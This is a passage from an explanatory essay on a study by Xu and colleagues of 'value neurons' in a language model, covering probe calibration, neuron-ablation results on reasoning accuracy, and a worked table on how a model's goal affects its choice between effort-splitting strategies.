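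The scale comes from how Xu and colleagues train the probe. They minimize squared error, which is smallest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. If the model has an even chance of solving a problem, predicting 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, and predicting its cube, 0.125, gives 0.39. But they then score the probe by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which would be the same if every prediction were cubed. To test the scale, one would check whether the model solves about 70% of the problems for which the probe predicts 0.7. Even then, the test would establish a scale only for the probe's output, because the non-linear probe could undo a distortion in the neurons themselves.

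The value neurons also seem to matter to the model's performance. Setting value neurons that made up 1% of a layer to zero reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested separately. Setting random neurons to zero reduced it only to 74.6%. In a test on one of the four layers, accuracy also fell sharply on other reasoning problems but hardly changed on factual questions. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they removed may just be ones with large activations. Even if the model does need the value neurons to reason well, it doesn't follow that its goal is to increase the value they represent.

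Even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated and the model used them to choose between strategies, we still wouldn't know the scale of its goal. For example, the model might have two ways to divide its effort between two questions. An even split gives it a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. An uneven split guarantees a correct answer to one and leaves a 10% chance on the other. If success on each question is independent, the better split depends on the model's goal.

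| Goal | Even split | Uneven split | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many right answers as possible, on average | 1.2 | 1.1 | Even |
| Both answers right | 36% | 10% | Even |
| At least one answer right | 84% | 100% | Uneven |

The probabilities are the same in every row, and under all three goals a higher chance of success on either question is better when the other chance is held fixed. If the goal is to get a single answer right, the probability of success is also the expected utility, so the goal can be measured in the same unit. With more than one question, we also need to know how the model trades one success against another, which we could learn from its choices between such strategies.
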